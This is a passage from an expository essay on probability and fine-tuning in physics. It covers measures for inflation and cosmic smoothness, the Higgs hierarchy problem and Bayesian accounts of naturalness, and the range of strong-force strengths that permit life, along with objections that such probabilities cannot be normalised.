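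This argument is strong if the laws are reversible and the observable region behaves almost like a closed system. Carroll and Tam say that they assume both and that a final theory of quantum gravity might not be reversible. The disagreement depends on physics that nobody yet knows, so a better choice of measure would not settle it.

Carroll and Tam still see a use for inflation. Without it, the region that became our observable universe was about a centimetre across, or about 10<sup>34</sup> Planck lengths, when its expansion rate was at the Planck scale, and it had to be extremely smooth throughout. With inflation, a patch one Planck length across is enough, and it can be much less smooth. Fewer exact states meet these conditions, but they are simple to describe, and an unknown process might produce a small patch more easily than a large one. Inflation would then make the initial conditions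 easier to explain, but a theory of them would still be needed. Carroll and Tam apply the same reasoning to inflation that never ends.

### Four objections to these probabilities

Schiffrin and Wald doubt that any of these numbers are probabilities. One of their four objections is that an infinite measure gives answers that depend on the cut-off, as it did for inflation. *Entropy and the Typicality of Universes* (2015) answers this objection with a space of possibilities whose total measure is finite. It still has to assume how probable each solution is, and acknowledges that these probabilities are unknown.

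Another objection concerns that assumption. Nothing has shuffled the universe as molecular motion shuffles a gas. Its largest waves take about as long to change as the universe has existed, and its expansion keeps altering the conditions under which they evolve. Schiffrin and Wald deny that ignorance can replace shuffling, since "nothing can be derived from ignorance". They say the measure would give probabilities only if something like Penrose's Creator had picked the initial conditions at random. Gibbons and Turok concede much of this. They describe their measure as a reasonable expression of ignorance and say they have no argument that it is unique or physically relevant.

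Another objection is that perfectly uniform universes make up a set of measure zero among all possible universes, so results for them may not hold for universes that are only nearly uniform. Schiffrin and Wald compare this to drawing a line across a field that is part yellow and part red. Most of the line may lie in the yellow part even though the red part is larger.

To include uneven universes, one has to ignore waves below some length, because there are infinitely many of them. If this shortest length is fixed, the number of waves changes as space expands, and Liouville's theorem no longer applies. If it stretches with space, some waves that matter today were once shorter than the Planck length. Schiffrin and Wald choose a stretching limit and include *n* density waves and 2*n* gravitational waves. With a late comparison, the probability of *N* e-folds becomes

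*e*<sup>−(3 + 7*n*)*N*</sup>

Including just one density wave and two gravitational waves reduces the probability of 60 e-folds from *e*<sup>−180</sup> to *e*<sup>−600</sup>. When universes are compared at an early time instead, the same correction brings the probability even closer to one. The more realistic model therefore widens the gap between the two answers.

Schiffrin and Wald's remaining objection applies most directly to the smoothness calculation. Counting the exact states that fit the present gives a false past, as it did for Albert's half-melted ice cube. They say that where the second law of thermodynamics holds, such reasoning is "essentially guaranteed to give the wrong answer". Carroll and Tam calculate their fraction in the same way, by starting from a smooth later universe and counting the pasts that could have led to it.

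Schiffrin and Wald recommend proposing a simple past and testing what it predicts. A simple hot beginning predicts the amounts of light elements we observe, which is why cosmologists believe the early universe made them. Their belief doesn't depend on showing that most possible pasts of today's universe include this process. Schiffrin and Wald think the case for inflation should rest on the same kind of evidence.

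### Whether the measure offers clues

Carroll knows of these criticisms and responds that he is looking only for clues to missing physics. He thinks we learn very little from a feature that is typical by this measure, but that an atypical one might be such a clue.

This defence works well for flatness. Many cosmologists had taken the figure of 10<sup>−55</sup> as a clue, and it was an important part of the original case for inflation. The measure shows that the clue came from an assumption nobody had justified. Carroll doesn't need a real probability to make this point.

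The defence is much less convincing for the probability of inflation, which can be either 10<sup>−78</sup> or nearly one, depending on when we apply a limit. Neither value is useful until someone justifies the timing.

Smoothness is the hardest case. Carroll agrees with Schiffrin and Wald that the real universe did not begin the way most of the counted histories did. He presents the tiny fraction as a measure of how much cosmologists assume when they adopt the Past Hypothesis. But the same kind of counting gives an even smaller fraction for a glass of water. When one gram of ice melts in water at five degrees Celsius, the total entropy rises by about 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Fewer than one in *e*<sup>10<sup>21</sup></sup> of the exact states the glass could now be in came from a state with that extra gram of ice.

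Ice in a glass of water is in a tiny fraction of the possible states, but nobody looks for new physics to explain it, because we know the ice came from a freezer. A tiny fraction is therefore not enough to make something a clue to new physics. The smoothness of the early universe is a more promising clue because nobody knows of anything earlier that could explain it. That missing explanation is a good reason to look for a law or process that would make a smooth beginning likely, and it would be just as good a reason if the fraction were far larger.

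## The small mass of the Higgs boson

Physicists could at least derive a measure from the laws of motion to assess the smoothness of the early universe, but they have no such measure for the constants in those laws. Many particle physicists still regard one of these constants, the mass of the Higgs boson, as improbably small, though they disagree about what "improbably" could mean here.

The Higgs boson is the particle of a field that fills all of space and gives electrons, quarks and some other particles their masses. Experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva discovered it in 2012 and measured its mass at about 125 GeV. A GeV is a billion electronvolts, a unit physicists use for both energy and mass. A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV.

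### A cancellation to 34 digits

The Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, does not predict the Higgs mass. Physicists expect the theory to hold only up to some energy cut-off, Λ, above which a deeper theory has to replace it. The cut-off could be as high as the Planck scale, about 10<sup>19</sup> GeV. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the observed mass *m* as the sum of two parts:

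*m*² = *m*<sub>0</sub>² + (*h*/16π²)Λ² + …

The bare mass *m*<sub>0</sub> is a parameter that represents the physics above the cut-off. The second term is a quantum correction that comes mainly from the Higgs field's interaction with the top quark, the heaviest known particle. The strength of that interaction is *h*.

In units of GeV², the observed *m*² is about 1.6 × 10<sup>4</sup>, while Λ² is 10<sup>38</sup>. If the correction is about as large as Λ², it exceeds the observed value by a factor of about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup>, so the bare term has to cancel it to about 34 digits. The hierarchy problem is the question of why the Higgs mass is so far below the Planck scale when no known mechanism produces this cancellation. Including the factor of 16π² reduces the required cancellation to about 32 digits, and a lower cut-off reduces it further.

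The masses of the other particles in the Standard Model do not have this problem because their corrections grow only with the logarithm of the cut-off. In 1980 the physicist Gerard 't Hooft proposed a test, now called technical naturalness, that explains the difference. A small parameter passes if setting it to zero would give the theory an extra symmetry. That symmetry rules out quantum corrections to the parameter when it is zero, so the corrections must be proportional to the parameter, and a small value stays small. The electron's mass passes this test, unlike the Higgs mass.

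A cut-off is partly a mathematical device, and some methods of calculation avoid it. Dimensional regularisation, which treats spacetime as having slightly fewer than four dimensions, produces no term in Λ². *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980-2000* (2026) recounts that around 1979 Steven Weinberg privately circulated a preprint arguing that this method removes the hierarchy problem. He then saw that the Higgs mass would still be sensitive to any heavy particles added to the theory, so he withdrew it and asked his friends to tear up their copies. *What is the Hierarchy Problem?* (Peskin, 2025) explains that any particle of mass *M* that interacts with the Higgs field contributes a term like the one above, with *M*² in place of Λ², and that dimensional regularisation does not remove this term.

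Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, therefore separates two problems. The intrinsic problem is the cancellation against the cut-off, and he suspects that it may be spurious. The extrinsic problem is a cancellation between the masses of real heavy particles,

*m*² = *M*<sub>X</sub>² − *M*<sub>Y</sub>²

and it arises only if such particles exist. Grand unified theories, which merge three of the four known forces, usually include some at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> GeV. If there are none, and if gravity does not have the same effect, the Standard Model has no extrinsic problem. The 34 digits are therefore a conditional result, which depends on what physicists find at energies far beyond their experiments.

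### Sensitivity from a single theory

In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice proposed a measure of how delicate such cancellations are. If a theory predicts an observable *O* from an input *x*, the sensitivity is

Δ = |∂ ln *O* / ∂ ln *x*|

This is the percentage measure applied earlier to the axion. If there are several inputs, the largest Δ counts. For a simple cancellation, *z* = *x* − *y*, the two sensitivities are

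Δ<sub>*x*</sub> = *x*/|*x* − *y*| and Δ<sub>*y*</sub> = *y*/|*x* − *y*|

Suppose *x* is 1,000 and *y* is 999, so *z* is 1. Raising *x* by one per cent, to 1,010, raises *z* to 11, an increase of 1,000 per cent, so Δ is 1,000. With the Higgs figures, the sensitivity of *m*² is about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup>.

This calculation needs only one theory and one set of parameter values, not a distribution over universes. As in the dark-matter example, the result depends on which quantities are treated as inputs. Someone who treats *z* and *y* as the inputs and calculates *x* from them gets a sensitivity of 1, because *z* is then its own input. Profumo cites an analysis by Joshua Rosaler and Robert Harlander that traces much of the apparent need to tune the Higgs mass to choices of this kind. Physicists who take *x* and *y* as the inputs usually reason that the parameters of the high-energy theory are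 more fundamental.

To get a probability from the sensitivity, one needs a distribution. Wells (2018), in *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories*, supposes that *x* and *y* are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. He adds the two sensitivities to get

*F* = (*x* + *y*)/|*x* − *y*|

On a square graph of *x* against *y*, the points where *F* exceeds some large value form a thin wedge around the diagonal. The probability of landing in the wedge is the fraction of the square it covers, 2/(*F* + 1). For 1,000 and 999, *F* is 1,999 and the probability is one in a thousand. The probability is the same if both numbers range from 0 to a million instead, because *F* depends only on the ratio of *y* to *x*.

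Other distributions change the answer. If an unknown law always kept *y* within one part in a million of *x*, *F* would certainly exceed a million. Wells argues that such a sharply peaked distribution would point to a deeper principle. He thinks the true distribution is generally not very different from a flat one, so highly tuned theories are usually improbable and the search for a replacement is worthwhile, though it may fail. His assumption that *x* and *y* are independent matters more than the flatness, because a solution to the hierarchy problem would provide a law that ties them together.

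### Whether the parameters must be random

In his later paper, Wells presents the extrinsic problem as a paradox with three premises:

1. Just below the Planck scale, a conventional quantum field theory describes nature and contains every interaction that its symmetries allow.
2. Something selected the parameters of that theory at random, without regard to their effects at low energies.
3. Nature contains many undiscovered particles, some with masses near the Planck scale.

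Together, these premises imply that the Higgs mass should also be near the Planck scale. It is not, so either at least one premise is wrong or an extreme coincidence has occurred. Supersymmetry, the most popular proposed solution, rejects the first premise by adding a new kind of symmetry that gives every known particle a partner. The partner's correction to the Higgs mass cancels the original particle's correction.

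Rejecting the second premise removes the problem without new particles. Wells does not insist on any particular random process, which might have been, for example, a quantum event at the birth of our universe. But he argues that if ours is the only universe and its parameters are simply what they are, nobody can call them improbable, and "there is no Hierarchy Problem if there is no contingency". Theorists could still compute sensitivities, but these would have no connection with probability, and he thinks naturalness would then be useless.

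Wells nevertheless accepts the second premise. He says scientists have an intuition of contingency that they can recognise but not rigorously analyse. Giving it up, he argues, would make many other puzzles meaningless, including why there is more matter than antimatter. He also points out that an object's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals its gravitational mass, and that physicists did not accept this as a coincidence.

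That example counts against Wells's own conclusion. Physicists could ask why the two kinds of mass were equal without supposing that a random process had set them. Wells is right that a low chance requires a process that produces chances, but a coincidence can be a reason to look for an explanation even when there is no such process.

In a proposal called *N*-naturalness, the alternatives all exist in one universe, as *N* copies of the Standard Model, or sectors, with different Higgs masses. *Searching for the N-naturalness tower of neutrinos* (2026) explains that the values of *m*² are spaced about Λ²/*N* apart, so with enough sectors one of them should have a small Higgs mass without any cancellation. For a cut-off of 10<sup>10</sup> GeV, about 10<sup>16</sup> sectors would reduce the spacing to (100 GeV)². The theory has a parameter *r* that equals 1 if the spacing is exactly as expected.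 Physicists can reduce *r* by hand if the lightest Higgs boson is still too heavy, but this brings back some of the tuning. Even if the different Higgs masses all exist, the theory therefore needs an assumption about how they are spread.

Hossenfelder rejects the distribution whether or not there is a random process. She objects that physicists assume a width of about 1, so their conclusion only reflects that assumption. This objection applies directly to the Higgs mass, for which they imagine values spread almost evenly up to the Planck scale. She also appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that theories should contain nothing unnecessary. Physicists need only one value of each parameter to calculate any observable, so she argues that they should drop a distribution over unobserved values, which adds structure without improving any prediction.

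She also asks why numbers should get special treatment. Physicists assume that space is curved in a certain way, or that quantum states are vectors, because these assumptions fit what they observe. Nobody asks how probable the assumptions were. She thinks physicists can accept a measured number in the same way. She agrees that the Higgs mass is sensitive to high-energy parameters but sees no reason to think that a less sensitive theory is more likely to be true.

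### Fowlie's reply

Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, answers that both critics misunderstand the probabilities, which are credences, not chances. He imagines a computer program that prints either 1 or 0, using either random noise or a calculation of the 10,000th binary digit of pi. In both cases, a user who doesn't know the answer can express the uncertainty as a probability, even though the digit of pi could not have been different.

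The same point answers the argument from Occam's razor. The distribution describes the physicist's state of knowledge and is not part of the theory, so removing it would not make the theory simpler. Fowlie adds that even someone who wanted to use a single value would not know it exactly, because every measurement has some uncertainty.

He then calculates how strongly the small mass counts against a theory that needs a cancellation. To keep the algebra simple, he uses the mass *M* of the Z boson, which carries the weak force and gets its mass from the Higgs field. He rounds it to 100 GeV and sets Λ at 10<sup>18</sup> GeV. Each of his two theories has one unknown parameter, *μ*:

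- In the simple theory, *M*² = *μ*².
- In the cancellation theory, *M*² = Λ² − *μ*².

Fowlie assumes complete ignorance of the size of *μ* and gives it the same logarithmic prior in both theories, so every factor of ten is equally probable. Under this prior, the probability that *μ* lies in a narrow range depends only on the width of the range as a percentage of *μ*. The Bayes factor can then be calculated in three steps.

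1. In the simple theory, *M* equals *μ*. For *M* to fall in a range one per cent wide around 100 GeV, *μ* must fall in a range one per cent wide.
2. In the cancellation theory, *μ*² = Λ² − *M*². Differentiating gives *μ* d*μ* = −*M* d*M*, and dividing by *μ*² gives

   |d*μ*/*μ*| = [*M*²/(Λ² − *M*²)] × |d*M*/*M*|

   The allowed range of *μ*, as a percentage, is therefore narrower than the range of *M* by the factor in square brackets.
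3. The prior is the same everywhere on the logarithmic scale, so the two probabilities are in the same ratio as the two widths. The Bayes factor for the cancellation theory against the simple one is

   *M*²/(Λ² − *M*²) ≈ (10²)²/(10<sup>18</sup>)² = 10<sup>−32</sup>

The exponent is 32 here, compared with 34 earlier, mainly because Fowlie's cut-off is ten times lower, which makes Λ² a hundred times smaller. With a cut-off of 10<sup>19</sup> GeV, he would have got 10<sup>−34</sup>.

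This Bayes factor is one divided by the Barbieri-Giudice sensitivity of *M* to *μ*. Fowlie had earlier found the same relation for supersymmetric theories in *The little-hierarchy problem is a little problem* (2018). A sensitivity alone implies nothing about probability, but a logarithmic prior turns it into a penalty of the same size.

### Priors that remove the penalty

Fowlie looks for other priors that would make the two theories equally good, or favour the cancellation, and argues that each has a serious drawback.

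| Prior for *μ* | Bayes factor for the cancellation theory | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, with the same range in both theories | 10<sup>−32</sup> | None, if ignorance of scale is the right starting point |
| Logarithmic, with 10<sup>32</sup> times as many factors of ten in the simple theory | 1 | No reason to expect such different ranges |
| Proportional to *μ*² on the logarithmic scale, in both theories | 1 | Both theories predict a mass near the cut-off |
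| Narrow spike at the required value, in the cancellation theory only | 1 or more | The prior already contains the answer |

The second prior is absurd, because if *μ* could range over 10 factors of ten in the cancellation theory, it would have to range over 10<sup>33</sup> factors of ten in the simple one. The spike is hardly better, because if the simple theory's prior covers 18 factors of ten, the spike can be no wider than a few parts in 10<sup>31</sup>. Nobody would choose such a narrow prior without knowing the measured mass, unless a law of physics singled out that value.

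The prior proportional to *μ*² is a much more serious rival. On an ordinary scale, it spreads credence evenly over *μ*², the quantity that appears in both theories' equations. If *μ*² is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and Λ², then so is *M*², whichever theory is true. Each theory then gives a mass below 100 GeV a probability of 10<sup>−32</sup>, so the measurement favours neither.

Fowlie objects that this prior only makes the two theories equally bad at predicting the mass. That is correct, so the prior does not make the hierarchy any less puzzling. But the cancellation is not what makes the mass improbable under this prior, since the simple theory has no cancellation and predicts the mass just as badly. The factor of 10<sup>−32</sup> measures the penalty for a cancellation only if small masses would have been unsurprising without one, and that assumption comes from the logarithmic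 prior.

There may be a physical reason to choose a logarithmic prior for the Higgs mass. Peskin explains that the proton is so much lighter than the Planck scale because the strong nuclear force is weak at high energies and grows slowly as the energy falls, so a modest coupling at high energy produces an exponentially smaller mass scale. If the Higgs mass had a similar origin, spreading credence evenly over the strength of a coupling could spread it roughly evenly over the logarithm of the mass. The logarithmic prior would then rest on a mechanism as well as on ignorance. But this justification requires already having such a theory in mind, and physicists have not found the one that applies to the Higgs boson.

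### Rival theories and their prior odds

The final odds between two theories depend on their prior odds as well as the Bayes factor. Hossenfelder had objected that Bayesian comparisons favour supersymmetry because they don't penalise it for its extra assumption, the symmetry itself. Fowlie agrees that the prior odds should include this penalty. Someone who initially thought theories without large corrections were 10<sup>32</sup> times less plausible than theories with them would find the two equally plausible after seeing the evidence. But Fowlie argues that changing the odds by a factor of 10<sup>32</sup> would still be remarkable.

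This is a good answer to anyone who accepts his prior for *μ*. A physicist who initially gave the simple theory odds of one in a trillion would end up favouring it by 10<sup>20</sup> to one. To reject that conclusion, Hossenfelder would have to penalise the theory far more heavily for its one symmetry. But there is no agreed way to calculate such a penalty, and the simple theory in Fowlie's example is only a stand-in for a real one, which must explain why the large corrections are absent and usually makes other predictions that can fail.

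Supersymmetry has had this difficulty. Its partner particles cancel the corrections only down to roughly their own mass, so many physicists expected to find them below about 1,000 GeV, within reach of the LHC. The experiments have found none. If the partners have masses around 10,000 GeV, Fowlie's formula, with that figure in place of Λ, gives a penalty of about 10<sup>−4</sup>. Physicists call the remaining gap between the Higgs mass and the partner masses the little hierarchy problem. This penalty is far less severe than 10<sup>−32</sup>, and in his earlier paper Fowlie favoured a simple version of supersymmetry over the Standard Model by about thirty orders of magnitude, even after the first LHC results.

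The Bayesian argument in the same paper depends on having a rival theory. Fowlie, following the physicist Edwin Jaynes, holds that however improbable the data are under a hypothesis, they give reason to doubt it only if they are more probable under some alternative. On this view, the hierarchy problem is simply the observation that a better theory may exist, and it is pressing because physicists can easily imagine theories without the large corrections. The claim that the Higgs mass is improbable then becomes a claim about which theory deserves more belief.

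### Credence and merely possible universes

Fowlie's prior still ranges over values of *μ* that nobody has observed. Each value would give a universe with a different Z mass, so the prior defines an ensemble in the broad sense that includes merely possible universes. But he does not have to believe that any of the other universes exist, or even that they could have existed, just as someone unsure about a digit of pi need not think that pi could have been different.

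Wells's claim that naturalness is useless without random selection is too strong. Even if a universe's parameters are "just so", physicists may not know them, and two theories can still differ in how well they predict them.

Someone who gives the 10,000th binary digit of pi an even chance of being 1 can point to the digits already computed, about half of which are ones. If that fraction had been different, a different credence would be reasonable. We have no record of parameters similar to *μ* in other universes, so Fowlie has to rely on ignorance of its scale. The comparison with pi shows that credences about a fixed quantity make sense, but it gives no reason to prefer an even spread over log *μ* to an even spread over *μ*².

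### Naturalness as independence of scales

Another account of naturalness does not require these choices. The philosopher Porter Williams argues that the hierarchy problem concerns the independence of physical scales. Physicists can normally study one scale without knowing the details of others. Astronomers, for example, can calculate the Moon's orbit without knowing what the electrons in its atoms are doing. In quantum field theory, too, the unknown details of high-energy physics usually have little effect at low energies. But to calculate the Higgs mass from a deeper theory with a Planck-scale cut-off, one would have to know that theory's parameters to about 34 digits. *Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of Hossenfelder's book on beauty in physics, also separates insensitivity to high-energy physics from probability, and describes a value obtained by subtracting two much larger numbers as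 fragile.

Hossenfelder replies that high-energy processes remain separate from low-energy ones even if the Higgs mass is unnatural. The electrons in the Moon, for example, still do not affect its orbit. The Higgs mass is sensitive to hypothetical changes in the parameters of the deeper theory, which no physical process can make. She is right, so the hierarchy problem does not affect any calculation that physicists now make. It does limit their ability to explain the Higgs mass from a deeper theory that they know only approximately.

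Whether physicists should expect this depends partly on how well the expectation has worked before. Hossenfelder lists three successes that physicists commonly cite: the small mass of the electron, the small difference in mass between charged and neutral pions, and the rarity of certain particle decays. In the first two cases, physicists recognised the problem only after finding the particles that solved it. The third led to the prediction of the charm quark, the only prediction she knows of that came from naturalness. She also lists three failures: the Higgs mass, the cosmological constant and the near-perfect symmetry of the strong force between matter and mirror-reflected antimatter. Profumo answers that the successes rested on arguments about symmetry and sensitivity, to which her criticism of undefined probabilities does not apply. Even so, one successful prediction is limited evidence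 that the expectation is reliable.

Profumo separates three ideas that physicists call naturalness: protection by a symmetry, independence of scales, and a number such as the Barbieri-Giudice sensitivity. He accepts Williams's account of the Higgs mass without reservation. He criticizes people who read such a number as a probability, and offers another interpretation. If an observable has sensitivity Δ to a parameter, measuring the observable to one per cent fixes the parameter to one per cent divided by Δ. In Fowlie's cancellation theory, a one per cent measurement of the Z mass would fix *μ* to one part in 10<sup>34</sup>.

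This uses the same derivative as Fowlie's Bayes factor, but Fowlie also multiplies it by a prior. Profumo, who thinks observation cannot single out a correct prior, uses only the derivative. He denies that a parameter is improbable just because it is sharply determined. The calculation with *μ*² supports his caution because it removes the penalty without changing the derivative.

Williams and Fowlie also interpret the LHC's failure to find new particles differently. Williams takes it as evidence against a reasonable expectation about the separation of scales in nature. Fowlie regards naturalness as a consequence of Bayesian logic, which no experiment can refute, so on this view the result can only shift the odds among particular theories. Wells adds that the LHC has searched for supersymmetric partners only up to about ten times the Higgs mass. He thinks the hope of finding them in that range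 was based on the lowest masses at which theorists began to feel uneasy about tuning, and that partners with masses around a million GeV might still be acceptable.

Peskin would want an explanation even if there were no large number to explain. The Higgs field gives particles mass only because the *m*² term in the equation for its energy is negative, which makes empty space settle into a state where the field is not zero. The Standard Model does not explain why the term is negative. Physicists can explain a similar change of state in a magnet or a superconductor from the behaviour of atoms and electrons, and Peskin wants an equally concrete mechanism for the Higgs field. In several of the theories he favours, the top quark's strong interaction with the field makes the term negative. He could not learn whether that mechanism is correct from a distribution under which a Higgs mass of 125 GeV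 was ordinary.

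## The constants of nature and the range that allows life

The puzzle about the Higgs mass does not depend on the existence of life, but many other fine-tuning claims are that life would have been impossible if some constant had been slightly different. Physicists don't need a distribution over universes to work out how a changed constant would affect atoms and stars. *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* separates this step from the assignment of probabilities and describes the degree of tuning as unsettled.

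### How far the strong force could change

The strong nuclear force holds protons and neutrons together in atomic nuclei. The traditional limits on its strength come from two very small nuclei, the deuteron and the diproton. In our universe, a proton and a neutron can bind weakly to form a deuteron, but two protons cannot bind to form a diproton.

The strong nuclear force would bind the diproton if it were 6 or 17 per cent stronger, depending on how one models the nucleus, according to Fred Adams in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*. Protons in stars could then fuse much more easily, and some physicists expected stars to burn about 10<sup>18</sup> times brighter and faster. Barnes (2015), in *Binding the Diproton in Stars*, calculated the structure of such stars and found that their centres would adjust until the stars had familiar brightnesses and lifetimes. Adams adds that their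 cores would be at about one million degrees instead of 15 million. Neither Adams nor Barnes now treats a bound diproton as a limit on life.

The deuteron would be unbound if the strong nuclear force were 4 to 8 per cent weaker, depending on the estimate. The Sun makes helium in steps, the first of which fuses two protons into a deuteron and releases a positron and a neutrino. An unbound deuteron would fall apart in about 10<sup>−23</sup> seconds, so another proton would have to join it within that time to continue making helium this way.

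Barnes and Lewis (2017), in *Producing the Deuteron in Stars*, extended Adams's stellar model to cover this case. When a deuteron falls apart before another proton arrives, it leaves a free neutron, which can decay back into a proton. This cycle makes no helium but produces a neutrino and an antineutrino, which escape and carry energy away. Barnes and Lewis found that a ball of gas would cool rapidly, or the pressure of its electrons would stop it contracting, before it could become a star powered by nuclear reactions. They call this the "most definitive boundary" between universes that probably permit life and those that probably do not.

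Adams disagrees, arguing that stars could still build nuclei and supply energy for long periods without stable deuterons, and he places the limits much further out. His lower limit is the strength of the strong force below which a carbon nucleus would split, because it would be less tightly bound than two nuclei with half as many particles each. With electromagnetism at its present strength, this limit is about a quarter of the strong force's actual strength. Electromagnetism pushes protons apart, so the limit varies as the square root of electromagnetism's strength. If electromagnetism were 16 times weaker, the strong force could fall to a sixteenth of its actual strength.

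Adams's upper limit comes from iron, the most tightly bound nucleus. Its binding energy is about 8.8 million electronvolts per particle, a little under one per cent of the energy in a proton's mass. If the strong force were about 100 times stronger, the two energies would be similar and nuclear reactions would work very differently. His range therefore covers a factor of 400.

| Strength of the strong force (ours = 1) | Effect | Would life fail? |
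|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.25 | Carbon nuclei split | Yes, according to Adams |
| Below 0.92 to 0.96 | Deuterons fall apart | Probably, according to Barnes and Lewis; no, according to Adams |
| Above 1.06 to 1.17 | Diprotons hold together | No, according to both Barnes and Adams |
| Above about 1.5 | Almost all hydrogen burns in the early universe | Yes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
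| Above about 100 | Binding energies rival the masses of particles | Adams uses this as a cautious upper limit |

The two sides disagree even about carbon. In his 2021 review, Barnes writes that carbon and all larger nuclei become unstable if the strong force is only a few per cent weaker than is needed to bind the deuteron. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports much tighter limits for stars to produce plenty of both carbon and oxygen, but Adams's lower limit is for carbon nuclei to exist at all.

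Part of the disagreement comes from nuclear physics that nobody can yet calculate reliably. The deuteron also depends on the masses of the two lightest quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Adams cites an estimate that the deuteron would no longer hold together if the sum of these masses rose by 40 per cent. The formula that Barnes and Lewis quote gives a threshold of about 170 per cent. They add that, as of 2016, direct calculations from the theory of the strong force gave no clear answer, so they varied the force itself.

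The rest of the disagreement is about what life needs. Adams uses a generous standard, counting a universe as habitable if it has complex nuclei, planets, long-lived stars and galaxies, and assuming that observers of some kind will follow. But the narrower limits are best treated as provisional, because the diproton limit was accepted for decades until someone calculated how the stars would behave and found it was wrong. The deuteron limit is at least based on a calculation of that kind.

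### From a range to a probability

To turn either range into a probability, we need to know which strengths were possible and how probable each was. The figures below use two invented distributions. One is uniform over strengths from 0 to 1,000 times our value, and the other is uniform over the logarithm of the strength, from a thousandth of our value to 1,000 times it. The narrow range runs from the deuteron limit to the hydrogen limit, and the wide one is Adams's.

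| Distribution | Narrow range, 0.94 to 1.5 | Wide range, 0.25 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Even in the strength | 0.06% | 10% |
| Even in the logarithm | 3.4% | 43% |

Replacing the narrow range with Adams's raises the probability by a factor of about 180 under the even distribution and about 13 under the logarithmic one. Switching from the even to the logarithmic distribution raises the narrow range's probability by a factor of about 60. As with the dial, the choice of distribution can matter as much as the physics. Both distributions also stop at 1,000, although no known law sets a limit there.

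### The normalisability objection

McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, asked what happens without such a limit. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, independently made many of the same points. Both groups criticised an argument for God's existence, but their objection applies to any argument that starts from the improbability of a life-permitting universe. Colyvan and colleagues accept that life requires constants close to the actual ones but deny that this makes our universe improbable.

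As far as logic goes, a constant could be any number. If nothing favours one value over another, it seems natural to spread probability evenly over all of them. But no distribution can do this, even for positive numbers alone:

1. Divide the positive numbers into intervals of length one: 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on without end.
2. An even distribution gives every interval the same probability, *p*.
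3. The total is *p* + *p* + *p* + …, and it has to equal one.
4. If *p* is above zero, the total is infinite. If *p* is zero, the total is zero.

An even distribution over an unbounded range is therefore not normalisable, which means no scaling can make its probabilities add up to one. Step 3 uses countable additivity, the standard rule that when possibilities on an endless list exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

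One might try to avoid the problem by starting with a finite range and letting it grow. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, imagines a constant *K* with a value of 12.4 that must lie between 8.0 and 20.2 for life to exist. If *K* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and an upper bound *L*, the probability of life is

(20.2 − 8.0)/*L* = 12.2/*L*

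He compares this with a constant that could lie anywhere between 10<sup>−10</sup> and 10<sup>10</sup>. Nobody would call that range narrow.

| Upper bound *L* | Range 8.0 to 20.2 | Range 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>3</sup> | 0.0122 | Almost 1 |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 0.0000122 | Almost 1 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.22 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 0.01 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.22 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 10<sup>−10</sup> |
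| No bound | 0 | 0 |

In the limit, the narrow and the enormous life-permitting ranges both have probability zero, so if the narrow range made life improbable, the enormous one would make it exactly as improbable. Critics call the case of the enormous range coarse tuning, and they think an argument that treats the two cases alike must be a bad one. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) likewise objects that an even measure could not express the difference between a tiny life-permitting range and a huge one.

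Counting values instead of measuring lengths does not help, because any interval contains as many real numbers as the whole line. Colyvan and colleagues add that if a life-permitting universe has probability zero, the probability of a designer given such a universe is undefined, which blocks the next step of the argument.

The table also shows that the wide range is about 800 million times as probable as the narrow one for every bound above 10<sup>10</sup>. This ratio is lost only when the bound is removed. The objection therefore still allows us to say that one range is much narrower than another, but it removes the basis for saying how improbable either one is.

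### Whether other values are possible

Restricting the range to physically possible values would make it finite, but on the usual definition, only the actual value is physically possible. Colyvan and colleagues conclude that logical possibility allows too many values and physical possibility too few, and that any range in between would have to be chosen arbitrarily. They add that this choice would itself need fine-tuning.

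This is a strong objection to treating the probabilities as chances, unless a random process fixed the constants. It is a weaker objection to treating them as credences. A physicist can clearly ask what the same equations predict with a different value for the strong force, whether or not anyone calls the result possible. The constant may turn out to have only one possible value. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* mentions a simple field theory that physicists believe works in four dimensions only if its interaction strength is exactly zero. Someone who did not know this could still have been uncertain about the strength, just as someone can be uncertain about a digit of pi.

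Credences raise a different difficulty. We already know that the universe permits life, so our credence that it does should be one. The philosopher Bradley Monton answers that we have to set this knowledge aside and ask what we would have expected without it. Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, thinks that this is nothing unusual. The probability of evidence under a theory describes what the theory implies, so we never assume the evidence when calculating it. For example, the probability of heads on the theory that a coin is fair is one half, even after we have seen the coin land heads.

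### Bounds from physics and from what we can assess

Barnes also answers the normalisability objection. He points out that the problem affects every theory with a free constant, whether or not the theory concerns life. To test such a theory, physicists must average over the constant's possible values, which requires a normalisable distribution. They can often ignore the problem when they only want to measure the constant, because the unknown height of a uniform distribution cancels out, but it does not cancel when they compare whole theories. Barnes concludes that a theory with no usable distribution cannot be tested and hardly counts as a physical theory.

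He solves this for masses by ending the range at the Planck scale, where physicists expect present theories to fail. This limit has nothing to do with life, so it answers the charge that defenders choose the range to suit their conclusion. Hincks (2024) accepts in *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* that the Planck scale makes the range finite, but notes that it may not be the right place to stop and that the values below it may not be equally probable.

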